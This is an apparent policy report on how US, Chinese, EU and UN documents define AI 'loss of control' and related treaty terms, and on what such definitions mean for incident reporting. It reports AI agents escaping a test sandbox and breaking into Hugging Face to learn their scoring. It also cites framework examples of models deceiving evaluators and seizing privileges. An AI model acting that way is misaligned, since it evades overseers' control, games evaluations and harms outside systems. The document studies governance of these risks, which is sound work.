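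Inspectors inside the companies could fill the gap. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to admit independent evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. However, such inspectors may be limited in what they can tell anyone else. In an earlier exercise, the research group METR used internal data to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because the details could help other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes an observer who strongly suspects that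 the redacted evidence included perplexity scores. A month later, Anthropic published its perplexity scores after its main rival had done so.

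## Loss of control: the American and Chinese definitions compared

The English term "loss of control" and the Chinese term 失控 (shikong) are good translations of each other, but they tend to have different subjects. In English, a driver loses control of a car, while the Chinese phrase 汽车失控 means that the car has gone out of control. The American definition of loss of control for AI likewise describes what people can no longer do, while the Chinese definition also covers how the AI behaves.

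### Two definitions

Both definitions come from the parallel glossaries of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. Li Qiang, a military lawyer at the China University of Political Science and Law, wrote the Chinese entry. He found no established Chinese definition of loss of control for AI, so he started from the general meaning of "control".

Brookings defines loss of control as a context in which "humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system". The definition includes misalignment (a system pursuing goals that its makers did not intend) and a capability for deception, self-improvement and self-replication only as possible causes. Under this definition, a broken radio link could also cause a loss of control.

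The definition from Tsinghua CISS has two tests, and a system that meets either of them is out of control:

| Test | Chinese | Tsinghua's English |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | 人工智能系统不能按照人类预期的目标运行 | The system "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives" |
| Oversight | 人不能对人工智能系统的运行实施有效监督和干预 | Humans are "unable to exercise effective oversight and intervention over its operation" |

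The oversight test is close to the American definition. The objectives test is far wider, because any ordinary malfunction meets it. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that stops before it finishes cleaning has failed to do what people intended. This is not a loss of control under the American definition, because people can still direct and oversee the machine.

The Chinese wording of the objectives test is slightly narrower than its English translation. 不能 ordinarily means "cannot", which suggests a lasting inability, whereas "fails to" can describe a single lapse. A Chinese lawyer could therefore argue that one wrong answer from a usually reliable chatbot is not a loss of control. A spam filter that can never recognise wedding invitations would still count, however, because its inability is lasting.

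The Chinese oversight test also differs from the American definition in how much control people must lose. The American phrase "unable to direct or oversee", like "unable to read or write", normally means that people can do neither. The Chinese test requires both oversight and intervention, so losing one of them is enough. Suppose engineers can watch an AI agent copy itself from server to server but cannot stop it. This is a loss of control under the Chinese test, but not clearly under the American definition, because watching is at least part of overseeing. The American experts probably did not intend this. They could remove the doubt by writing that people are unable to do at least one of three things: direct the system, oversee it or stop it.

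"Oversee" is ambiguous too. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) argues that writers on AI often confuse oversight with control. It reserves "control" for what people do before or while a system runs, but oversight can also take place afterwards. A company that reads an agent's logs a week after a run has overseen the agent in this sense, though that review could not have prevented anything the agent did.

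The American glossary also defines an "out of control AI-powered military crisis". Such a crisis can begin with a technical failure that sets off a chain reaction governments cannot quickly stop. It can also arise when a government uses an AI-powered military system and is no longer confident that it can tell which of its own actions will escalate the crisis. In the second case, the system itself may work perfectly. The natural Chinese translation of "out of control" is again 失控, so a Chinese text could easily use one word for two different American terms.

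### Agents and weapons knowledge

In addition to its general definition, the Tsinghua glossary lists two narrower senses of 失控 from other Chinese documents. One is "behavioural loss of control" (行为失控), from a 2025 white paper on AI agents. It occurs when an agent departs from its predefined course because its objective does not match what people wanted, it mismanages resources or its behaviour drifts over time. The departure must also have unpredictable physical consequences (物理后果). A delivery robot that drives into a canal would qualify, but an agent that deletes a hospital's patient records might not, unless the deletion led to a patient receiving the wrong treatment.

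The other sense, from version 2.0 of China's non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework, concerns the knowledge needed to build nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Models learn some of the basic theory behind them from training data, and extremists could use a model to design or make these weapons. The framework calls this a 失控 of knowledge and capabilities. Governments lose control of the knowledge, though the AI may do exactly what its user asks. English-speaking experts would normally call this misuse or proliferation.

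If the two governments promised to "prevent loss of control", with 失控 in the Chinese text, China could reasonably expect American companies to keep weapons knowledge out of their chatbots' answers. The United States might be willing to promise that, but its definition of loss of control does not cover it, so a separate clause on weapons knowledge would be safer.

The framework also describes a more familiar danger, under a heading that includes the phrase 脱离人类控制 (escaping human control). It does not rule out a sudden leap in AI's abilities, after which AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with people for control. Li cites this passage as a reference for his definition, but the definition includes none of these elements. The scenario is closer to the American list of causes, which also includes self-replication. The two sides therefore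 seem to agree on the worst case but disagree on how much else the term covers.

Other Chinese sources use the term more narrowly. According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control related to AGI as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. That judgement would make no sense if the term included malfunctions, which happen every day. President Xi's usage is harder to interpret. Contributors to DigiChina identified a speech at the World AI Conference as his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI, but doubted that he meant misalignment as safety researchers understand it.

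### "Overall" and "effective" control

The Tsinghua entry ends with two tests that international courts have used to decide when a state is responsible for an armed group. In Li's summary, a state has "overall control" if it helps organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions as well as financing, training or equipping it. It has "effective control" of a particular act only if it directly ordered that act. The International Court of Justice developed the effective control test in 1986, in a case about American support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted the looser overall control test in 1999. Li suggests that both could apply to AI by analogy, with "the AI system" in place of the armed group.

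The analogy with overall control works fairly well. A company that builds a fleet of AI agents, pays for their computing power and plans their work has overall control of them, even if it does not choose each step. But effective control is a poor standard for AI agents, which are useful because nobody has to order every act. An agent that picks a train and buys the ticket without asking its user is outside effective control in this sense, but governments do not need to be warned about such cases.

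Lawyers also use these tests to decide whether a state is responsible for an act, and a state that lacked control is less likely to be held responsible. If AI agents from a government laboratory attacked a foreign ministry without orders, the government could deny responsibility because it had not ordered the attack. An agreement on AI would therefore need to state that reporting a loss of control does not excuse the government that reports it.

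The word "effective" (有效) now has two meanings in a single glossary entry. "Effective oversight" in the general definition means oversight that works, while "effective control" in the legal test depends on direct orders.

### "Uncontrolled risks"

The glossary quotes version 2.0 of the framework in Chinese and English, and three of the English phrases differ from the Chinese:

| Chinese | English in the glossary | Closer translation |
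|---|---|---|
| 失控风险 | "uncontrolled risks" | risks of loss of control |
| 如不能有效管控 | "Without insufficient management" | if people cannot manage this effectively |
| 人工智能失控事件 | "incidents where AI loses control" | incidents in which AI goes out of control |

The first phrase comes from a principle that calls for strictly preventing 失控风险 that threaten humanity's survival and development. An uncontrolled risk is one that nobody is managing, such as the risk of fire in a building without alarms. A company could end an "uncontrolled risk" by appointing a manager and writing a plan, even if its AI could still escape human control. The glossary is also inconsistent in this mistake, since it elsewhere translates the same Chinese words as "risk of loss of control".

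"Without insufficient management" reverses the intended meaning. Taken literally, the sentence means that extremists may acquire weapons knowledge if management is sufficient. This mistake is more embarrassing than "uncontrolled risks" but less dangerous, because any reader will see that something is wrong. "Uncontrolled risks" makes sense in English, so a negotiator could miss the mistake.

"Incidents where AI loses control" implies that AI had control in the first place. In the Chinese phrase, AI is what goes out of control (失控). The translator seems to have kept AI as the subject but used an English verb that needs a person as its subject.

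The slips probably come from the framework's official English version. SESEC reports that the framework appeared as a bilingual document, with the English at the back. Sheehan and Singer quote several phrases from the official English that match the glossary word for word. One quotation begins with the words that directly follow "Without insufficient management" in the glossary. They quote neither that phrase nor "uncontrolled risks", so the match is strong evidence but not proof. Tsinghua's editors may have altered the text, though they would have had little reason to.

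Chinese state media translated the principle differently. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) uses "uncontrollable risks", meaning risks that nobody could manage, and China Daily uses "runaway risks". "Runaway" is the closest of these to the Chinese because it at least suggests a machine that people can no longer stop.

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework is guidance, not law, but a legal scholar told CCTV News in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can judge companies against it. Its official English contents page correctly translates the principle's heading as "preventing loss of control", but translates 衍生安全风险 as "secondary safety risks" in one heading and "derivative safety risks" in another.

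The principle now gives priority to 智能体行为失控 (agents whose behaviour goes out of control). It no longer mentions 失控风险 (loss-of-control risks) that threaten humanity's survival, though another principle still covers threats to survival in general. Elsewhere the framework uses 失控 for a single machine going wrong in a warehouse or on a production line, so the word can describe anything from one faulty robot to a contest with humanity for power.

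### Definitions from outside the dialogue

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act published in July 2025, treats loss of control as the risk that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The American definition does not mention shutting the model down. Because of the word "reliably", a model that usually follows instructions but occasionally ignores one could qualify.

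The European wording refers to people losing an ability, which implies that they once had it. Some writers argue that people never had control of AI and so cannot lose it. A developer could make the same argument about a model that nobody had ever been able to shut down. The American and Chinese definitions avoid this problem because they refer to an inability, whether or not people once had the ability.

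The *International AI Safety Report*, by a panel of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reserves "loss of control" for more serious cases. Its 2025 edition described AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. According to a survey of definitions in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), the 2026 edition also refers to systems that operate outside human control. If the definition requires a lasting loss, an agent that escapes control for two days does not meet it, however much damage it does.

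In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) replace the single threshold with three grades: Deviation, Bounded loss of control and Strict loss of control. The grade depends on how severe the outcome is and how long it persists. According to Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation that published the work, they first looked at definitions in aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity. Aviation is a useful precedent because investigators can classify an event as a loss of control in flight even if the pilots recover.

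In this scheme, either misalignment or pure malfunction can trigger the two higher grades. The Tsinghua definition also counts malfunctions, which is reasonable because a malfunction in the software that runs a power grid could be as dangerous as a scheming AI. However, the definition sets no minimum severity, so it treats a malfunction in a power grid and one in a vacuum cleaner alike.

Chin and colleagues complain that most writers define loss of control without first defining control. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Someone in control must be able to choose and change their goals. They also need a working cycle of observing, deciding and acting, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and subordinates or machines whose goals are sufficiently aligned with theirs.

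On this view, control depends on whether people can still get what they want, and they could lose it without any AI gaining it. Suppose a city relies on AI to schedule its food deliveries, and the schedules become so erratic that shops run out of bread. Officials can still switch the software off, but they have lost control of the food supply, at least until they find another way to run it. Chin and colleagues note that such losses do not require superintelligence and have been possible for a long time.

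Their definition is also relative, because one person may have control when another has lost it, and someone may lose control of a minor matter while keeping control of a major one. This helps in analysing an accident, but in a treaty the definition would cover far too much, since almost any failed plan involving a computer could qualify.

### Three events

Two cases make the practical differences easier to see. In the first, a chatbot tells a student that New START allowed each side 1,500 deployed warheads, when the limit was 1,550. In the second, members of an extremist group persuade a chatbot to explain how to make a chemical weapon.

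The third case is a real incident from July 2026. OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated, but the agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. METR concluded in August that the agents' main aim seemed to be finding out how OpenAI scored the test.

| Definition | Factual error | Weapons knowledge | July break-in | Effect on a duty to notify |
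|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings | No | No | Arguable | Dispute over whether people were "unable" to act |
| Tsinghua CISS, general | Yes in English, arguable in Chinese | Depends whose objectives count | Yes | Far too many reports |
| Tsinghua CISS, behavioural | No | No | No, without physical consequences | Purely digital attacks go unreported |
| Tsinghua CISS, weapons knowledge | No | Yes | No | Covers misuse only |
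| EU code of practice | No | No, a separate risk | Probably | Reports likely, but "reliably" needs a standard |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | No | No | No | A warning comes too late |
| Stix and colleagues | At most Deviation | No | Deviation or Bounded | Depends on the grade chosen |
| Chin and colleagues | No, if errors are rare | Depends who is meant to be in control | Yes | Too broad to apply |

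The weapons case shows that the glossary's phrase "human-intended objectives" does not specify whose objectives count. The chatbot's developer intended it to refuse such requests, but it did what the extremists, who are also human, intended. Chin and colleagues would accept both that the developer lost control of its product and that the extremists achieved their goal.

The American definition is hardest to apply to the break-in. OpenAI had not told its agents to attack Hugging Face, and the supposedly isolated agents had found a way out. But if employees could have ended the test as soon as they noticed the attack, it is unclear whether they were unable to direct the agents or had only failed to. An American official who wanted to avoid reporting the incident could say they had only failed to. The Chinese definition leaves much less room for argument, because attacking a real company was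 plainly not an intended objective of the test.

Version 3.0 of the Chinese framework handles these cases better than the Tsinghua definition. It lists "hallucination", a model's confident invention of false information, separately from behaviour that departs from expectations (行为偏离预期). A Chinese negotiator could therefore exclude factual errors from a reporting duty without contradicting official guidance. The second category includes taking system privileges without permission, deceiving evaluators and refusing users' instructions. One of its examples is a model that broke out of a test and entered a real outside system to improve its score. This sounds like the July break-in, though TC260 names neither the model nor its developer.

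### What to report

If the two governments promised to report every loss of control through the incident channel they announced in September, the English version of the Tsinghua definition would require a very large number of reports. A chatbot that answered a billion questions a day and got one percent wrong would produce ten million reportable incidents a day. China would not expect the United States to report them all, but it could choose which American failures to complain about. It could also ask why the United States had not reported a case in which extremists obtained weapons knowledge. The United States could reply that no loss of control had occurred, and both governments would be correct under their own definitions.

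A clause that lists observable events would work better than one that depends on the term. It could require a report when an AI system:

- enters a computer outside the developer's control without permission
- keeps running after an authorised person has ordered it to stop
- copies itself to a computer that its developer did not choose

The July break-in meets the first condition, while the vacuum cleaner and the student's chatbot meet none of the conditions. Weapons knowledge would need its own clause. If the governments also wanted a name for the most serious cases, 脱离人类控制 would be a better Chinese term than 失控, because it specifies that the AI has escaped human control.

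Such a list would still need a threshold for severity, or it would cover an agent opening one wrong file on a customer's server. The threshold could follow Europe's code of practice, which requires companies that sign it to report serious incidents according to the harm involved. A serious cybersecurity breach involving a company's model, for example, requires a first report within five days, whether or not anyone calls it a loss of control.

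China has also done some of the groundwork. In September 2025, TC260 published guidelines for classifying, grading and responding to AI security incidents, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #23*. A duty to notify needs a scale for events, so these guidelines would suit it better than the framework's five risk levels. Those levels run from low to extremely serious and rate how dangerous a system might be before anything has happened, based on where it operates, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it.

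Neither government can report an event that its companies have not noticed. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that laboratories quickly tightened the restrictions on their agents after the summer's break-outs, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what the agents can do. If the duty to report began only when a company knew of an incident, companies would have an incentive not to look for one. The agreement would also have to specify what companies must monitor and how long they must keep the records.

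## Word lists and definitions in multilateral AI talks

A duty to report what AI systems do requires a definition of "AI system". Several international bodies have written definitions, and some governments have copied them into law. But the United States and China have not jointly approved any of these definitions in both English and Chinese.

### The OECD's definition of an AI system

The most influential definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy democracies. More than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions, universities and campaign groups met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. A committee of officials turned their work into a draft, which ministers adopted in May 2019, according to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The OECD decides by consensus,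 so any member could have held out for different wording.

The OECD's 2019 definition covered machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". In November 2023 its members replaced "human-defined" with "explicit or implicit". The OECD explains that developers do not write down every objective a system has. A chatbot picks up some of its objectives by imitating human writing, and a self-driving car that follows traffic rules protects lives even though nobody programmed that as a goal.

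The members also added "content" to the list of outputs to make clear that the definition covers systems that generate text and images. The OECD considers content a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision, so the old wording already covered it. Adding it was still sensible because it prevents a dispute like the one over lasers under the ABM Treaty.

The definition is short, which probably made consensus easier. The OECD (2024) published the technical detail in a separate memorandum the following March.

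The European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, a binding treaty, both use most of the OECD's revised wording. Digital Watch's *OECD's updated AI definition paves the way for EU's comprehensive AI regulation* had predicted this for the AI Act. The American statutory definition of AI, which the executive order on Super Intelligence also uses, still matches the OECD's 2019 definition almost word for word, including "human-defined objectives".

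Governments that use the same definition of AI may interpret it differently. In February 2025, the European Commission issued guidelines that exclude basic data processing and some simple prediction software from the AI Act's definition, but other countries do not have to follow them.

China is not a member of the OECD and has not adhered to its recommendation on AI. In June 2019 the G20 leaders, including President Xi, welcomed AI principles drawn from the recommendation, but the G20 text leaves out the definitions. Only the English and French versions of the recommendation are official. Anyone who translates it into Chinese must label the translation unofficial and add that the OECD cannot guarantee its accuracy.

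### An international standard and a Chinese one

American and Chinese engineers have worked on definitions together in a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The committee first met in Beijing in April 2018, and an American institute runs its secretariat. In July 2022, the committee published its terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989. National standards bodies try to resolve objections through discussion, then vote on the draft. A draft passes if two thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against, so neither the United States nor China has a veto.

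China published its own terminology standard, GB/T 41867, in October 2022. Chinese institutes, universities and companies wrote it, and the "T" means its use is voluntary. Its definition of an AI system closely follows the one in the ISO/IEC standard, though it is not a translation of that whole standard. It also gives English equivalents for its terms.

| Definition of an AI system | Objectives | Outputs |
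|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019, and the US statute | human-defined | predictions, recommendations, decisions |
| OECD, 2023, and the EU's AI Act | explicit or implicit | predictions, content, recommendations, decisions |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | human-defined | content, forecasts, recommendations, decisions |
| GB/T 41867 | 人类定义的 (human-defined) | 内容、预测、推荐、决策 (content, predictions or forecasts, recommendations, decisions) |

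The American statute and the Chinese standard are closer to each other on objectives than either is to the European law. Negotiators could probably agree quickly on the wording those two share, but it may leave a loophole for systems that choose their own goals.

The two standards would also help with the mismatch between the Brookings and Tsinghua definitions of AI, because both standards use "AI" for the research field and "AI system" for the product. An agreement could refer to AI systems.

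Engineers' definitions do not always suit diplomats. In ISO/IEC 22989, a system is controllable if a human "or another external agent" can intervene in how it works. An AI system that only another AI could stop would meet this definition but would not satisfy a promise of human control.

ISO and the IEC have no official Chinese version of ISO/IEC 22989, and only China has approved the Chinese wording in GB/T 41867. European standards bodies adopted ISO/IEC 22989 in 2023, and later Chinese standards refer to GB/T 41867 for their terms. No law is known to take its definition of AI from either standard. China's binding 2023 rules contain their own definition of generative AI.

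### The list that waited for the law

The European Union and the United States wrote a much longer list through their Trade and Technology Council, a forum they set up in 2021. The second edition of the list, *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in April 2024 and names six experts, three from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, one from the European Commission and two from European research organisations.

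The first edition defined 65 terms. The experts invited comments for four weeks in late 2023 and received 34 contributions. They favoured proposals backed by an authoritative source and rejected changes to 14 terms because the changes did not meet their criteria. They amended 24 terms and added 13. Nobody had commented on 24 of the original terms, which the experts took as evidence of an "emerging consensus". That is weak evidence, since people may have had no interest in those terms.

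The experts used the OECD's definition of "AI system". They based "machine learning" partly on ISO/IEC 22989 and "autonomy" on a Pentagon document and the AI Act. In the first edition, they had marked terms "pending" if legislation or official documents had not yet fixed their meaning, and they discarded comments on those terms. This avoided conflicts with future laws, but the list could not help lawmakers with the terms they had yet to settle.

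Some entries would be hard to extend to China. The list defines "human-centric AI" partly by its promotion of "democratic values". The list has no known Chinese version, and no law is known to rely on it.

### "Safe, secure and trustworthy" in Chinese

The United Nations General Assembly issues its resolutions in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish, so it has official Chinese wording for many English terms. It adopted its first resolution on AI on 21 March 2024. The United States led the drafting, more than 120 other countries co-sponsored the text, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote (Mishra, 2024, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*). China co-sponsored it, according to China Daily's *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits* (2024).

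The resolution promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. The Chinese draft is marked "Original: English" and dated 15 and 18 March, days before adoption. UN translators therefore probably chose the Chinese wording, and delegations had little time to discuss it. The Russian text translates the phrase differently.

| English | Chinese | Meaning | Russian | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 安全 | safe or secure | безопасных | safe or secure |
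| secure | 可靠 | reliable | защищенных | protected |
| trustworthy | 值得信赖 | worthy of trust | надежных | reliable |

The final Chinese text of the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) translates "secure" as 可靠 ("reliable"), because 安全 (anquan) covers both safety and security. But the English text also names "reliable" as a separate quality of such systems. The Chinese text uses 可靠 there too, so it doesn't distinguish the two qualities. Further on, it translates "artificial intelligence systems security" with 安全, so Chinese readers can't connect "security" in that paragraph with "secure" in the title, as English readers can.

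Two other differences affect what the text requires. The English describes safe, secure and trustworthy systems as ones that "are" human-centric, explainable and so on, while the Chinese uses 必须 ("must"), which turns the description into a requirement. In paragraph 2, the English stresses that the standard of safe, secure and trustworthy AI needs to promote, not hinder, digital transformation, while the Chinese stresses the need to draw up standards (制定标准) for such systems. A government that wanted new international standards could therefore quote the Chinese text, and one that feared restrictive standards could quote the English.

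The Chinese text translates "human-centric" as 以人为本 ("putting people first"), which the Communist Party made a slogan under President Hu Jintao. The phrase conveys none of the democratic values in the transatlantic definition. These differences have done little harm because the resolution is not binding, but delegations checking a treaty would have had to resolve them.

On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a second resolution, which China sponsored and the United States supported, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. That resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), repeats the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" and much of the explanation that follows it, but leaves out three of the listed qualities: protecting privacy, being oriented towards sustainable development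 and being responsible. China's ambassador said that the two resolutions complemented each other. Each government had accepted the other's resolution with the phrase in it, which was easy because the phrase committed neither to anything specific.

### The UN panel and the Geneva Dialogue

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss the panel's findings. The panel's members include Martha Palmer, an American computational linguist, and Jian Wang of China. Its task is to document where scientists agree and disagree, according to its *Preliminary Report* (2026). Recording two competing definitions would fit that task, but choosing one for a treaty would be harder to reconcile with the panel's non-political mandate.

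Tech Policy Press's *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* objects to a statement in a letter from the panel's co-chairs that humans "do not control these systems". The article argues that "definitions structure policy" and that countries without their own AI researchers may rely on the panel's framing alone. The criticism has some merit, because the companies that build and run AI systems make many decisions about them. The statement would also complicate any definition of loss of control that assumes people once had control.

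The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries. The recurring themes listed in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* include gaps between countries, infrastructure, human rights and the protection of children, but not terminology. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* reports that one of the themes set in advance included the "linguistic" implications of AI, but this more likely meant how AI affects the world's languages than how to translate treaty terms.

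Governments are not known to have adopted any definitions through the panel or the Dialogue. They will have another chance in 2027, when the panel's first full report is due (United Nations, 2026) and the Dialogue meets again in New York.

### A draft treaty with 20 definitions

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, have written a full draft treaty for the United States, China and other countries. Article II of the draft defines 20 terms (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025).

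One proposed treaty defines artificial superintelligence as AI whose superhuman cognitive performance is sufficient to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test whether a system meets this definition. The introduction to the proposal defines the term differently, as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A system that was superhuman only at designing viruses might meet the treaty's definition but not the introduction's.

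The draft does not depend on anyone applying that definition to a particular system. If a developer exceeds the treaty's training limits without permission, the parties must assume that the developer is trying to create superintelligence. The limits are numbers:

| Activity | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Any training run | above 10²⁴ FLOP | banned |
| Further training of a model that existed before the treaty | above 10²³ FLOP | banned |
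| Any training run | above 10²² FLOP | needs approval and monitoring |
| A cluster of AI chips | above the capacity of 16 Nvidia H100s | must be in a declared, monitored facility |

The chip limit makes the training limits harder to evade. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would need a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could hardly complete a banned run. The lower limit on further training addresses models whose parameters are already public. Governments cannot recall those models, but they can try to stop developers from improving them much.

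The draft also deals with differences in numerical precision, which New York's law ignores. Developers must count either the actual operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. (A final text should also write the thresholds out in words, because a copying error can turn 10²⁴ into 1024.)

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. They chose numerical limits partly because these prevent disputes over how to read qualitative wording. Their definition of AI shows how hard it is to word a definition well. They adapted it from an American bill and concede that it may be too broad, since it might cover spellcheckers. But a narrow definition based on today's methods would encourage researchers to invent a method outside it.

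The draft treats its definitions as temporary. A technical body proposes changes to them. Its director-general can immediately change the training thresholds, the chip limit or the boundaries of banned research if waiting would be a security risk. Such a change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and each has a veto.

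Suppose a new training method makes models far more capable for the same compute, and the director-general halves the upper limit to 5 × 10²³ FLOP. If China objects, the old limit returns a month later, even though the method still works. Neither country would be likely to join without the veto. Other parties would have to obey the revised definitions without a vote on them, which may be much harder for countries such as India or France to accept.

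### What should come first?

The OECD holds that governments need a definition as a foundation before they regulate AI, and that a shared definition lets different countries' rules work together. Xiao Qian's call for a joint US–China glossary reflects a similar hope, and Gekker and colleagues also count harmonised terminology among the foundations of AI security.

The main objection is that a government cannot judge a definition until it knows what the definition will oblige it to do. The Chinese and American definitions of autonomous weapons, for example, differ partly because they have different consequences. The OECD's defenders can reply that its definition went into the AI Act and a treaty, although the OECD had written it for neither. That reply is good for "AI system", which only determines what a law covers, but less convincing for "loss of control", since a government that accepts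 a broad definition may later have to report many more incidents.

Scher and colleagues work in the opposite order, writing definitions to serve particular obligations, though they do not set out a general theory of negotiation. For example, they define "covered chip cluster" because another article requires countries to declare such clusters. Delegations that work this way risk agreeing on an obligation and discovering too late that they meant different things by it, as Washington did with the Chinese verb in the 1979 communiqué. To address this, the draft leaves details to annexes and lets the technical body revise definitions later. This works for a number that has become outdated, but if the United States and China disagree about what a word means, their vetoes could prolong the dispute indefinitely.

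Others would put technical work first. In its March 2024 resolution, the General Assembly called for "internationally interoperable" safeguards, practices and standards. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares areas of safety research by how far cooperation might advance dangerous abilities, expose secrets or give a partner a chance to do harm. It finds that research on verification and shared protocols may suit cooperation between rivals particularly well.

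Critics can object that engineers have no authority to settle political questions, such as whether AI safety includes control of political content. Standards are also usually voluntary, and large companies can spare more staff to write them than small countries can. Supporters can point to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, which Bucknall and colleagues mention. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the US government doubted that it could measure Soviet tests accurately enough. In the experiment, each side measured an explosion at the other's test site. The two countries signed a new verification protocol in 1990, and the treaty came into force that December. The technical work allowed the treaty to take effect, but only after the governments had chosen the limit themselves.
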